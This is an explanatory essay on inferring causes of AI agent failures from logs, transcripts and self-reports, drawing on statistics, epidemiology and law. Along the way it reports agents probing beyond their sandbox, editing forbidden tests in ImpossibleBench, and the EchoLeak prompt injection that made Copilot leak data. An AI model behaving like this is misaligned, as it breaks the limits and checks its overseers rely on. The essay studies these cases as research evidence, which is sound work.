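# How to treat AI system logs and self-reports as evidence about the causes of failures

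## Logs, transcripts and self-reports, and the causal questions put to them

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions such as searching a database, running code or sending a payment. When an agent fails, the investigators usually weren't watching, so they try to infer the cause from records. The software wrote some of these records automatically, and the model wrote others about itself. This work is called log analysis when it is done on benchmark tests, and incident analysis when an agent has done harm in real use. Aviation and healthcare have established practices similar to incident analysis. Most of the tools for reasoning about causes come from statistics, epidemiology and the law.

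### The refund example

Suppose an online shop has an agent answer its customers. One customer has two recent orders, first a kettle and then a lamp. She writes that the kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for her money back. The agent's standing instructions (its system prompt) include a refund policy with the line "Damaged goods, most recent order: refund without photograph." The shop meant that customers must send a photograph for anything older. The agent calls the order-lookup tool, which times out halfway and returns only the lamp order, with its number, date and price but no item name. The agent refunds the lamp. The next day an employee asks what went wrong, and the agent replies that it "misread the policy".

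The case is invented, but agents do make mistakes of this kind. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects failures from published studies, including refunds and charges of more than double the correct amount.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final outcome. The harness is the software that passes the model its inputs, executes its tool calls and writes the log. The refund run leaves five records.

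| Record | In the refund run | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action log | The lookup call, the single order it returned, the refund call and its success code | The harness; the results inside it come from the environment, here the shop's order system |
| Transcript | The policy, the customer's message, all the model's text and calls, the tool results | The shop, the customer, the model and the order system; the harness puts the pieces in order |
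| Chain of thought | Before the refund call: "Policy covers the most recent order, so I can refund this one" | The model, before it acts |
| Later explanation | "I misread the policy" | The model, after the failure and on request |
| Judge's label | "Policy error" | A reader: usually a second language model (a judge), sometimes a person |

The chain of thought here and the later explanation are both self-reports, meaning statements by a model about its own reasons, states or actions.

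Kirgis and colleagues also sort the artifacts of a run by the component that produces them. They use "harness" more narrowly, for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks its calls and handles grading, and "scaffold" for the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. However these terms are defined, instructions tend to reach the model from several places at once, and it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

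### Why it matters who wrote a record

The harness logs the refund call when it executes the call, regardless of what the model has written about it. The entry is therefore good evidence that the call went out at that time with that order number, but it doesn't record why. The tool result is good evidence of what reached the model, but it lists only one of the customer's two orders, so it is poor evidence of what she had bought.

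The model's text is direct evidence only of what the model wrote. To infer the reason for the refund from "I can refund this one", an investigator has to assume that the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses such reasoning as a source of hypotheses but warns that it is not always faithful to the process behind the final output. To rely on the model's explanation from the next day, the investigator also has to assume that it wasn't shaped by the employee telling the model that something had gone wrong.

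The judge's label adds no new observation. If the judge read a transcript that included the words "misread the policy" and then wrote "policy error", the employee has two documents that agree because the label repeats the transcript. They count as one piece of evidence, which is easy to forget once the labels have their own spreadsheet column.

On a benchmark, the grader decides whether a run failed. It is a program or a judge that compares the agent's result with an expected answer, and graders make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had a policy inconsistent with the expected answer, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they dropped those tasks,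 the agents' average score for solving a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An investigator who had searched the flawed tasks' transcripts for the agent's error would quite possibly have mistaken something else for one. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision too.

### What it means for a factor to have caused the failure

The suspected factor is the cut-off order list. The outcome Y is 1 if the refund is wrong and 0 if it is right. Y(1) is the outcome of this run with the cut-off list, and Y(0) is the outcome the same run would have had with the full list. The effect of the cut-off list on this run is Y(1) − Y(0). The cut-off list caused the wrong refund if Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0.

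The notation follows the statistician Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which builds on Donald Rubin's work. Holland gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both values on the same unit. The shop's log shows that Y(1) = 1, but it would not show Y(0) even if the harness had recorded every byte. A more complete log gives more detail about what happened, but it can't record what would have happened otherwise.

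Holland describes two ways around this. The first is to assume that the unit behaves the same way on another occasion. Most people who flick a light switch and see the light come on would say they know what both positions of the switch do, but they would be less sure if the light had been flickering by itself all evening. This assumption often fails for language models because, with the usual random sampling, the same input can lead to different actions. The second is to estimate an average effect over many units, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], by comparing runs that had the factor with runs that did not. This works only under assumptions about why the runs differed, above all that no confounder (a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome) explains the difference in outcomes. Both methods rest on assumptions that usually cannot be tested with the data.

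An effect is also always relative to some alternative, and Y(0) has no value until somebody specifies that alternative. The cut-off list may well have caused the wrong refund compared with a full list. But the alternative could also be an explicit error message or no reply from the tool, and the agent might have acted differently in each case. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, make the same point about a woman who developed diabetes after taking 80 mg of a drug daily for three years. The question could compare 80 mg with none, 80 mg with 40 mg, or three years with two.

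The agent's explanation, "I misread the policy," fits this standard poorly. For Holland, a cause must be something each unit could have been exposed to or not. The shop can rewrite the policy line or repair the lookup tool, but it has no obvious way to remove the misreading without changing the rest of the run. The explanation is therefore hard to test until someone restates it as a claim about something that can change, such as the wording of that line.

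Courts call the counterfactual definition the "but for" test. Under it, the cut-off list caused the wrong refund if the agent would not have refunded the kettle but for that list. The test is known to fail when either of two faults would have been enough on its own. Suppose the misleading policy line would have produced the wrong refund even with a full list, and the incomplete list would have produced it even under a clear policy. Repairing either one alone would not prevent the refund, so neither passes the test, and an investigator who repairs each one separately will wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

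In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causality, which Halpern recounts in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets one judge whether Suzy's throw was a cause by considering a situation in which Billy does not throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the general form: A is a cause of B if, conditional on some appropriate C, A passes the but-for test. In the refund case, the question is whether the cut-off list makes the difference once the policy is clear. There is still dispute over which conditions are appropriate, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four prominent proposals.

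### This failure, and failures like it

The employee who asks "what went wrong?" may want to know what caused a particular wrong refund, or why the agent issues wrong refunds as often as it does. The first question is about what philosophers call token (or actual) causation, and the second is about type causation. Dawid and Musio illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court found that general causation had not been established at doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, left the question open for 80 mg, and found that specific causation could not be established in the two test cases.

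The single-case question is the odder one. The employee already knows that the list was incomplete and that the refund was wrong, so no event is missing from the story. Only the relation between the two events is unknown. Dawid and Musio express the answer as a probability of causation:

PC = Pr(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y(1) = 1)

Here X = 1 means that the factor was present. PC is the probability that the run would have gone right without the factor, given that the factor was present and the run went wrong. Because no one can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same run, data on other runs generally cannot determine PC exactly. But they can show that it is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the failure rate with the factor divided by the failure rate without it.

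To see where the lower bound on PC comes from, suppose the shop sees wrong refunds in 20% of runs with a cut-off list and 2% of runs with a full one. These figures are made up. Of every 100 runs with a cut-off list, 20 fail. With full lists, about 2 of the 100 would have failed, so at most 2 of those 20 would have failed anyway, and at least 18 failed because the list was cut off. RR is 10 and PC is at least 0.9. The calculation assumes that this run resembles the others (exchangeability) and that whether a run had a cut-off list carries no information about how it would have gone with either kind of list (ignorability). Dawid and Musio call ignorability a strong assumption that will often be inappropriate. A risk ratio above 2 puts PC above one half, the civil courts' "balance of probabilities", but PC can also be above one half when the ratio is below 2, because the formula gives only a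 lower bound.

The cut-off list is very probably a cause of the failure in this run. Suppose that lists come back incomplete in one run out of 200. In 100,000 runs, that makes 500 cut-off lists, which lead to 100 wrong refunds. The other 99,500 runs produce 1,990. Repairing the tool would prevent about 90 of these 2,090 wrong refunds, leaving about 2,000. If a clearer policy line halved the errors in runs with a full list, it would prevent 995. The tool is therefore the best-supported cause of this one failure, but the policy line better explains the overall error rate.

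It might also never notice the policy line, because every run has it. Geoffrey Rose's *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) explains that if everyone in a population is exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, comparing the sick with the healthy will reveal only markers of susceptibility, not that cause. Comparing the shop's failed runs with its successful ones might well show that customers with two recent orders get wrong refunds more often. That finding is true and somewhat useful, but the shop has to run the agent with a different policy line to see the line's effect.

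"Why" questions are also open-ended, unlike questions about effects. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) observes that researchers often end up recasting "why" questions as forward questions, in which they pick a possible cause and ask what changing it would do. To do this, they need a list of possible causes.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

When Ezell and colleagues wrote, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included a call for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but the EU had not yet described how to conduct one. They model their approach on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an incident back through a chain of causes. They sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and match each group with the information an investigator would need.

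System factors stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding code. In the refund run, the ambiguous policy line is a system factor because it is in the system prompt. The scaffolding is also one if it gave the model a partial order list without warning. Training could have contributed too, for instance if human raters had rewarded quick refunds over clarifying questions. To check these factors, Ezell and colleagues ask for system documentation, change logs, system artifacts such as the scaffolding code, and separate logs of each scaffolding component's inputs and outputs.

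Contextual factors are specific to the deployment or task: how the user defined the task, the tools, and the information the agent had. The timeout is one, and the customer's message may be another, because she gave no order number. Ezell and colleagues describe a case similar to the timeout, in which a support agent falls back on generic advice whenever rate limits block its access to a customer's order history. The relevant records are the user's prompts, any outside information the agent received, and the tool's version, documentation, errors, and state before, during and after the call. The boundary between the two groups is not always clear, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor in whichever group best helps to find a fix.

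Cognitive errors are breakdowns in one of four functions, and the refund fits any of them:

- Observation: the agent overlooked that the customer had asked about a kettle and that nothing in the tool result mentioned one.
- Understanding: it took a rule about photographs for a rule about which order to refund.
- Decision-making: it saw the ambiguity and did not consider asking her.
- Action execution: it settled on the right order and put the wrong number in the call.

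"Misread the policy" would be an error of the second kind. Ezell and colleagues treat all four kinds as descriptions of observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind behind them. They also place cognitive errors last in the causal chain before the incident, as results of system and contextual factors. So even if the agent did misread the policy, the policy line and the cut-off list are both still possible causes.

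The records for this last group, cognitive errors, are the thinnest. The paper's table of information needs lists as relevant to them the model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, log metadata, and the settings and model access that an investigator would need to reconstruct the incident. Except for the metadata, settings and model access, these are all the model's own output.

Ezell and colleagues' case study was EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Using public advisories, they could name plausible system and contextual factors, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To settle this, they would want the email itself, the intermediate prompts and outputs,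 the reasoning traces, and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

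## When a comparison between runs shows a cause

If the records of one failed run don't establish its cause, investigators can instead use many runs to estimate an average effect. That effect is their estimand, the exact causal quantity they want to measure. The difference between two failure rates in the logs may not equal the estimand. In statistics, identification means showing that the data, together with stated assumptions, are enough to compute the estimand.

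### A re-check tool that seems to do harm

In this invented example, a developer gives an agent a tool for re-checking its work and lets the agent decide when to call it. The developer then collects 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones.

| Tasks | Runs with the tool | Failures | Runs without the tool | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
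| Hard | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The failure rate is lower with the tool on both easy and hard tasks. The tool looks harmful only in the bottom row, where 33% of the runs with it failed, compared with 18% of the runs without it. The agent called the tool mostly on hard tasks, which fail more often anyway, so difficulty is a confounder.

The crude rates go wrong because they weight the two kinds of task differently. Hard tasks make up 80% of the runs with the tool, which gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%. They make up only 20% of the runs without it, which gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. The adjustment formula uses the same weights for both:

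P(Y(x) = 1) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | x, z) P(z)

Here x is whether the run used the tool, z is the difficulty of the task, and P(z) is the share of all tasks with that difficulty. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5% with the tool and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% without it. So the tool prevents failure in an estimated 7.5 runs out of 100. This estimate applies when half the tasks are hard. If 90% of the tasks were easy, the rates would be 8.5% and 14%, and the tool would prevent 5.5 failures per 100 runs.

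### A reversal in real runs

Earlier studies of coding agents repeatedly reported that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked this on 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. All 19 agents took longer on their failed runs than on their successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs.

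These comparisons do not show that long runs help. When one agent's runs are compared across tasks, difficulty varies, and every agent takes more steps on harder tasks. Comparing different agents on the same task holds difficulty fixed, but a stronger model may both work longer and succeed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they could not hold both the agent and the task fixed at once. They also say they cannot fully eliminate residual confounding.

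### Six assumptions

The adjustment formula follows in three steps:

1. P(Y(x) = 1) = Σ_z P(Y(x) = 1 | z) P(z). This only averages over the levels of difficulty.
2. = Σ_z P(Y(x) = 1 | x, z) P(z). This step needs the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.
3. = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | x, z) P(z). This step needs consistency.

The last line contains only quantities the developer can count. Positivity ensures that every cell has runs to count. The other three assumptions connect the symbols to the columns of a log.

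| Assumption | In symbols | For the re-check tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | If X = x, then Y = Y(x) | "Used the tool" means the same thing in every run |
| No unmeasured confounding | Y(x) is independent of X given Z | Among tasks of equal difficulty, the runs with the tool would have gone no better or worse without it than the others did |
| Positivity | 0 < P(X = 1 given Z = z) < 1 for every z that occurs | Some easy runs used the tool and some did not, and likewise for hard runs |
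| No interference | Yᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Yᵢ(xᵢ) | Whether one run uses the tool does not affect any other run |
| Correct time order | Z comes before X, and X before Y | The task was hard before the agent called the tool, and the call came before the failure |
| Valid measurement | X\* = X, Y\* = Y, Z\* = Z, where the star marks the recorded value | The log is right about the call, the failure and the difficulty |

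Consistency fails when one column covers several different things. "Re-check" may mean reading the database again in one harness and asking the model to review its own answer in another, so an average over both doesn't predict the effect of either. Run length is an even worse candidate for a cause, because an agent can lengthen a run by reading more files or by repeating the same failed edit. Two runs with the same configuration in the log can also differ because the provider changed something between them. Mehtiyev and Assunção list differences in API versions and hardware among the threats to their results, because the benchmark's maintainers had gathered the runs over a long period.

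The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is Dawid and Musio's ignorability assumption, applied within each level of Z. Task difficulty is the obvious threat to this assumption because, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out, it can affect both an agent's success rate and the strategies it uses. For deployed systems, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists query difficulty, user group and routing (the rule that decides which model gets which request) as possible confounders. If a company routes its most demanding customers to its best model, that model's failure rate will look too high.

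The model also belongs on the list. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and finds that agents' behaviour has a stable structure that depends on the underlying model, even when task and harness are held constant. So if one model re-checks often and also solves more tasks, a comparison that pools models will make re-checking look like the cause of successes that are due to the model's ability.

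Positivity fails when every run in a group did the same thing. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that read code before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. But each agent hardly varies its approach from task to task. The one built on Claude 3 Opus starts editing immediately on every task, and the one that combines Claude 4 Sonnet with the OpenHands harness waits until about the tenth step on every task. No agent has enough runs of both kinds to separate the effect of reading first from the effect of having a better model. The model is a serious alternative explanation, because swapping it within a single harness, SWE-agent, changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points.

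Interference between runs is easy to overlook because a log lists them as separate rows. If agents share a memory, one agent's re-check may leave a correct note that keeps another agent's run from failing. The runs without the tool then fail less often than they would have on their own, and the tool looks less useful than it is. Interference is less visible in AgentCE-Bench, a test environment that can make tool calls fail at random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that its standard runner works on several tasks in parallel and draws the random failures from one shared stream of numbers. An extra call in one run can therefore change which calls fail in another.

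Time order matters because agents often re-check after something has gone wrong. A column that records only whether the agent used a tool doesn't show whether the call came before or after the error. Longer runs are also more likely to have a "yes" in that column, because they have more opportunities to make the call.

The last assumption, valid measurement, applies to the confounder as well as the suspected cause and the outcome. Researchers often use the size of the correct code change as a proxy for task difficulty. But Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though each needed at most ten changes in a single file and human annotators had rated it at under an hour. An analyst who adjusts for the size of the change would treat these tasks as easy and leave some of the confounding in place. The analyst can instead estimate difficulty from how often agents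 succeed, and *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* provides such estimates for 17 benchmarks. The estimates should exclude the runs under study, because otherwise a tool that helps agents succeed would make the tasks it was used on look easier. For the outcome, Kirgis and colleagues warn that inconsistent judges, brittle matching rules and changing reference answers can distort grades. Missing records and wrongly labelled transcripts also cause errors.

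The log usually can't confirm these assumptions, but it can refute some of them. For example, an empty cell in the table shows a positivity problem.

### A file of failed runs

Incident databases and studies of failure types often contain no successful runs, and a failure rate can't be calculated without them. Suppose the developer in the example had kept only the 255 failures. The re-check tool appears in 165 of them, or 65%, which could make it look harmful even if runs with the tool failed no more often than runs without it. Splitting the failures by difficulty wouldn't help. The tool appears in 5 of the 45 easy failures and 160 of the 210 hard ones, but the developer still wouldn't know how many runs of each difficulty succeeded with and without the tool.

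The file of 255 failures could contain exactly the same counts even if the tool did great harm. Suppose the agent had used it in only 25 of the 500 easy runs and 250 of the 500 hard ones. The failure rate on easy runs would then be 20% with the tool and 8% without it, and on hard runs 64% with it and 20% without it.

The developer doesn't have to keep every successful run. Epidemiologists who study hospital patients face the same problem, and they solve it with a case-control study, which adds a sample of people without the disease. If the developer keeps one success in five, chosen at random, it can expect to keep 19 easy runs with the tool and 72 without it, and 48 hard runs with the tool and 10 without it. The odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it are then (5 × 72) / (40 × 19), or about 0.47, on easy tasks and (160 × 10) / (50 × 48), or about 0.67, on hard tasks.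 These odds ratios match the ones from the full data, and both are below 1, so the tool's benefit reappears. The choice of which successes to keep must not depend on whether they used the tool.

Some automated systems learn from failures alone. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a way for agents to improve from past runs, includes a prompt for cases in which every run failed. A model given this prompt looks for repeated mistakes and writes rules meant to prevent the failures. These rules may be good guesses, but a mistake that recurs in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. There is evidence of this for verification failures, a common type. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 runs, whose makers reported that verification failures are frequent in successful runs too.

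Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem themselves when they re-analysed ActBench, a safety benchmark with 24,000 runs on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless task and a version of it that contains an attack. The attack reaches the agent through a carrier, which may be an online service's response or something stored locally, such as a workspace file or the agent's memory. They wanted to know which carrier delivers the attacks that lead to unsafe actions. Of the 9,199 runs in which an attack succeeded, 84.9% involved a service response.

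The share of successful attacks that came through service responses reflects how the benchmark's makers built it, and doesn't show that service responses are the more dangerous carrier. The makers used service responses in 225 of the 266 task pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify, or 84.6%. Attacks through service responses succeeded in 7,810 of 13,500 runs (58%), and attacks through local sources in 1,389 of 2,460 (56%). After adjustment for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. That interval allows a considerable effect in either direction, so the re-analysis doesn't show that the carrier is irrelevant either.

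Adjustment could do little here because positivity nearly failed. Only one attack method occurred with both carriers, in 195 task pairs with service responses and 12 with local sources. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could locate the moment the agent first saw the attack in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones. Among the runs where they could locate it, local attacks succeeded 66% of the time and service attacks 58%. But before computing any outcomes, they had decided that they needed to locate this moment in at least 70% of each carrier's runs, so they declared the measurement unusable.

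They also measured how often agents failed the harmless twin of each task, a check that other log studies could copy. Agents failed 13.5% of the harmless tasks in the service group and 8.8% of those in the local group. These tasks contain no attack, so the attack's carrier can't have caused the gap. The tasks in the two groups probably differ in other ways.

### Steps within a run

So far each run has had one suspected factor. Investigators more often want to know which of many steps caused the failure, and this is harder to determine because each step changes what comes after it.

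Take the shop agent again, with invented numbers. Suppose the order list is cut off at random in half of a large set of runs. After a cut-off list, the agent writes down the wrong order number in 80% of runs, and after a full list in 20%. The refund then goes wrong at these rates:

| Order list | Wrong number noted | Right number noted | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off | 60% | 20% | 52% |
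| Full | 50% | 10% | 18% |

The cut-off list raises the failure rate from 18% to 52%, an effect of 34 points. An analyst who adjusts for the order number by comparing runs within each of the two middle columns finds a difference of only 10 points. Adjusting for a later step removes the part of the effect that passes through it, and here the other 24 points pass through the wrong order number.

The remaining 10 points may be wrong too, even as an estimate of only the effect that bypasses the order number. If the agent saw the full list and still noted the wrong number, it did so for some other reason, perhaps a confusing message from the customer. Among runs with a wrong number, the analyst would then be comparing runs that had cut-off lists with runs that had confusing messages. If those messages also cause failures in other ways and nobody has recorded them, the comparison is biased.

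Leaving out all later steps solves the problem for the cut-off list, but not for the steps after it. Suppose the agent sometimes calls the re-check tool after noting the number. A wrong number may prompt the call and also makes failure more likely, so it confounds the tool's effect. The analyst has to adjust for the number when studying the tool but leave it out when studying the list. A single regression with every step as a predictor can't do both. The safe rule is to analyse each step separately and adjust only for what came before it. In long runs, the positivity problem soon returns, because few runs share the same history.

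Repeated runs of a benchmark give some idea of how strongly steps depend on one another. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Comparing runs within each combination holds the model and the task constant, which Mehtiyev and Assunção could not do. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. He then scored each run from 0 to 1 on how closely its tools matched the list. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average. A call to a tool outside the list also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it, against a baseline of 18.1%.

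Lee reasons that two runs of one model on one task differ only by chance, and concludes that straying from the usual tools causes failure. But chance affects everything in a run, including the details of each call. An early wrong search term might make the run fail and also lead the agent to unusual tools as it tries to recover. The timing fits this explanation at least as well as Lee's. The difference in scores was not distinguishable from zero halfway through the runs, became marginally significant at three quarters and was clear only at the end. Lee interprets the pattern as gradual drift, but accepts that some unobserved factor within a run could raise both the score and the chance of success. He proposes an experiment to settle the question. Until someone runs it, his estimate that restarting the runs that stray furthest would raise their success rate by 8.8 points is a prediction.

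Another approach is to find where failed and successful runs diverge. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* also has a prompt that asks for the earliest decision on which the runs diverged and a general rule to explain the difference. But two runs of a system that samples at random will almost always diverge somewhere, and the first difference may be harmless. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) interprets such differences more cautiously. It locates where coding agents' failed and successful runs diverge, but it calls the results population-level failure clues and does not claim to explain why a particular run failed. It recommends intervention studies as the next step.

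### Following agents as a cohort

Epidemiologists can't assign people to smoke, so they study causes like smoking by following a group of people over time, recording each exposure when it happens and seeing who falls ill later. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) applies this cohort design to AI agents. It treats each agent as a participant, its underlying model as its genes, and the number of tasks it has completed as its age.

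In their safety study, 200 agents, built on a total of nine models, each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The exposure was "curiosity", which they define as opening a file in the task folder that the task doesn't need. They told the agents which files were needed but did not forbid opening the others. The outcome was "probing", which includes opening things outside the folder, inspecting the machine and trying actions that the environment blocks. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 runs and probing in 18%.

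Jiang and Colditz stopped counting at the first act of probing in each task, so curiosity counted as an exposure only if it came before the probing. They compared agents that had already been curious in the current task with agents that had never been curious. They put agents that had been curious only in earlier tasks in a separate group, as a study of smoking would do with former smokers. After adjusting for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, they found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high after curiosity (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). They estimate that, if the association is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent about 25% of the probing (interval 5% to 38%).

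A second study followed 106 agents through 20 tasks to test whether agents that look at their data before choosing a method give fewer wrong answers. It measured how often each agent had checked its data on earlier tasks and whether its answer on the next task was wrong or missing. Each increase of one standard deviation in checking was associated with lower odds of a wrong or missing answer (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.67 to 0.98). If checking caused this difference, about 7% of the wrong answers could have been avoided if all agents had checked as often as the top quarter did, though the interval for this estimate reaches down to zero. When two agents with the same model worked on the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

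The measurements look solid. Fixed rules scored every command from the automatic logs, a separate language model agreed with the rules on at least 97.5% of tasks for each measure, and in each study a human reviewer agreed on all 50 randomly sampled tasks. Confounding is the bigger concern. An agent may decide at the start of a task to explore everything it can reach, and that decision would lead to both curiosity and probing. Adjusting for the model and the task doesn't remove this confounding. If this is what happens, hiding the unnecessary files would prevent the curiosity but not the probing. Jiang and Colditz say that unmeasured confounding remains possible and that they cannot test their causal assumptions with the data alone. They present the 25% as conditional on those assumptions.

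Jiang and Colditz chose not to assign curiosity because an agent told to explore shows obedience rather than curiosity. That objection is fair, but an experimenter could instead assign the opportunity to explore, for example by removing the unnecessary files from a random half of the tasks. This would directly test the preventive measure they have in mind, which is to limit the files an agent can open.

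### Randomising interventions within runs

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise at many points within each run. In their main experiments, the harness pauses each time the agent proposes a tool call. It records the proposal and everything that came before it, then either carries out the call directly or sends it to a stronger model for review, with equal probability. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

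Hₜ is the recorded history before decision t, and Aₜ is the assignment, 1 for review and 0 for direct execution. The design guarantees that P(Aₜ = 1 | Hₜ) = 1/2. Since the assignment doesn't depend on the task's difficulty, the model's hidden state or anything else missing from the log, the reviewed calls are comparable with the others. The researcher therefore doesn't have to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding. Positivity also holds for each single decision. The researcher must still assume consistency and no interference between runs, and measurement errors are still possible. For example, if reviewed runs wrote their corrections into a memory that other runs could read, randomisation would not prevent that interference.

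The effect of a review also depends on what happens later in the run. Sawarni and colleagues write Yₜ(a; π) for the outcome if the current decision gets assignment a and a rule π governs all later ones. The effect of one review, which they call a blip, is

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h]

They define three estimands, which the example of order cancellations makes clearer:

- The blip with randomised continuation is the average effect of reviewing a proposed cancellation when a coin toss still decides every later review.
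- The blip with no-treatment continuation is the average effect of reviewing that cancellation when no later call gets a review.
- The policy gain is the difference in the average outcome between reviewing every cancellation throughout a run and never reviewing anything.

The blip with randomised continuation is the easiest to estimate because the later decisions in the data already follow the right rule. It equals the mean outcome after a review minus the mean outcome after direct execution, for runs with the same history. Sawarni and colleagues make it more precise with a model that predicts the outcome from the history, m₁ if there is a review and m₀ if there isn't. They average the following score over the decisions of interest:

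D = m₁ − m₀ + 2A(Y − m₁) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m₀)

The last two terms correct the predictions with the actual outcome, and the factor of 2 comes from dividing by the probability of one half. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The other two estimands require an assumption about the form of the effects, because few runs in the data happen to follow the rule in question. For example, if a run has ten decisions left, the chance that none of them gets a review is 1 in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a model of how the effect of a review varies with the history and use it to subtract the effects of later reviews. If that model is wrong, the estimates and their intervals will be wrong too, even though randomisation has removed the need to assume that there is no confounding.

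They checked this on τ-bench Retail, where an agent handles orders for simulated customers. From 2,280 randomised runs with GPT-5 nano as the agent, they estimated the gains from nine policies, each of which reviews one type of call. They also tested each policy directly in 456 new runs. Both methods found gains for all nine policies, and the direct result fell within the estimate's 95% interval for eight of them. This is good support, though only for one agent on one benchmark.

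The effect of a review varied a good deal with the type of call. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes improved the success rate, but the interval for payment changes included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, but reviewing the ones that fetch account details helped. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls in the time and calculations category raised the score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For the tool in that category that constructs timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

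Results for single tools need some caution because the ToolSandbox analysis covers 49 groups of calls and its intervals are not adjusted for that many comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend treating such results as candidates to test in separate trials.

Another experiment tested an intervention meant to do harm. ImpossibleBench gives an agent coding problems, some with contradictory tests, and the instructions forbid editing the tests. After each failed attempt by the agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, a coin toss decided whether it received a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break this rule. The encouraging note raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points (0.6 to 6.1) after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth, when one attempt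 remained.

Each of these two figures is a causal effect, but the difference between them does not measure the effect of having fewer attempts left. The coin flip determined which note an agent received, but not which runs reached a fifth failure. Those runs are probably on harder or contradictory problems, where breaking the rule is more tempting at any stage. The intervals also overlap. Measuring the effect of fewer remaining attempts would require randomising the limit itself.

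Sawarni and colleagues suggest that blips could also be used to attribute a failure to particular decisions. This works well for a type of decision. If reviewing cancellations prevents many failures, then something that a reviewer can correct is going wrong at or around those calls. It is less convincing for a single failed run, because b(h; π) is an average over all runs with the same recorded history. Some of those runs would have failed despite the review, and others would have succeeded without it. To learn more about the failed run, investigators have to read it closely or replay it with a change.

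## What the log leaves out

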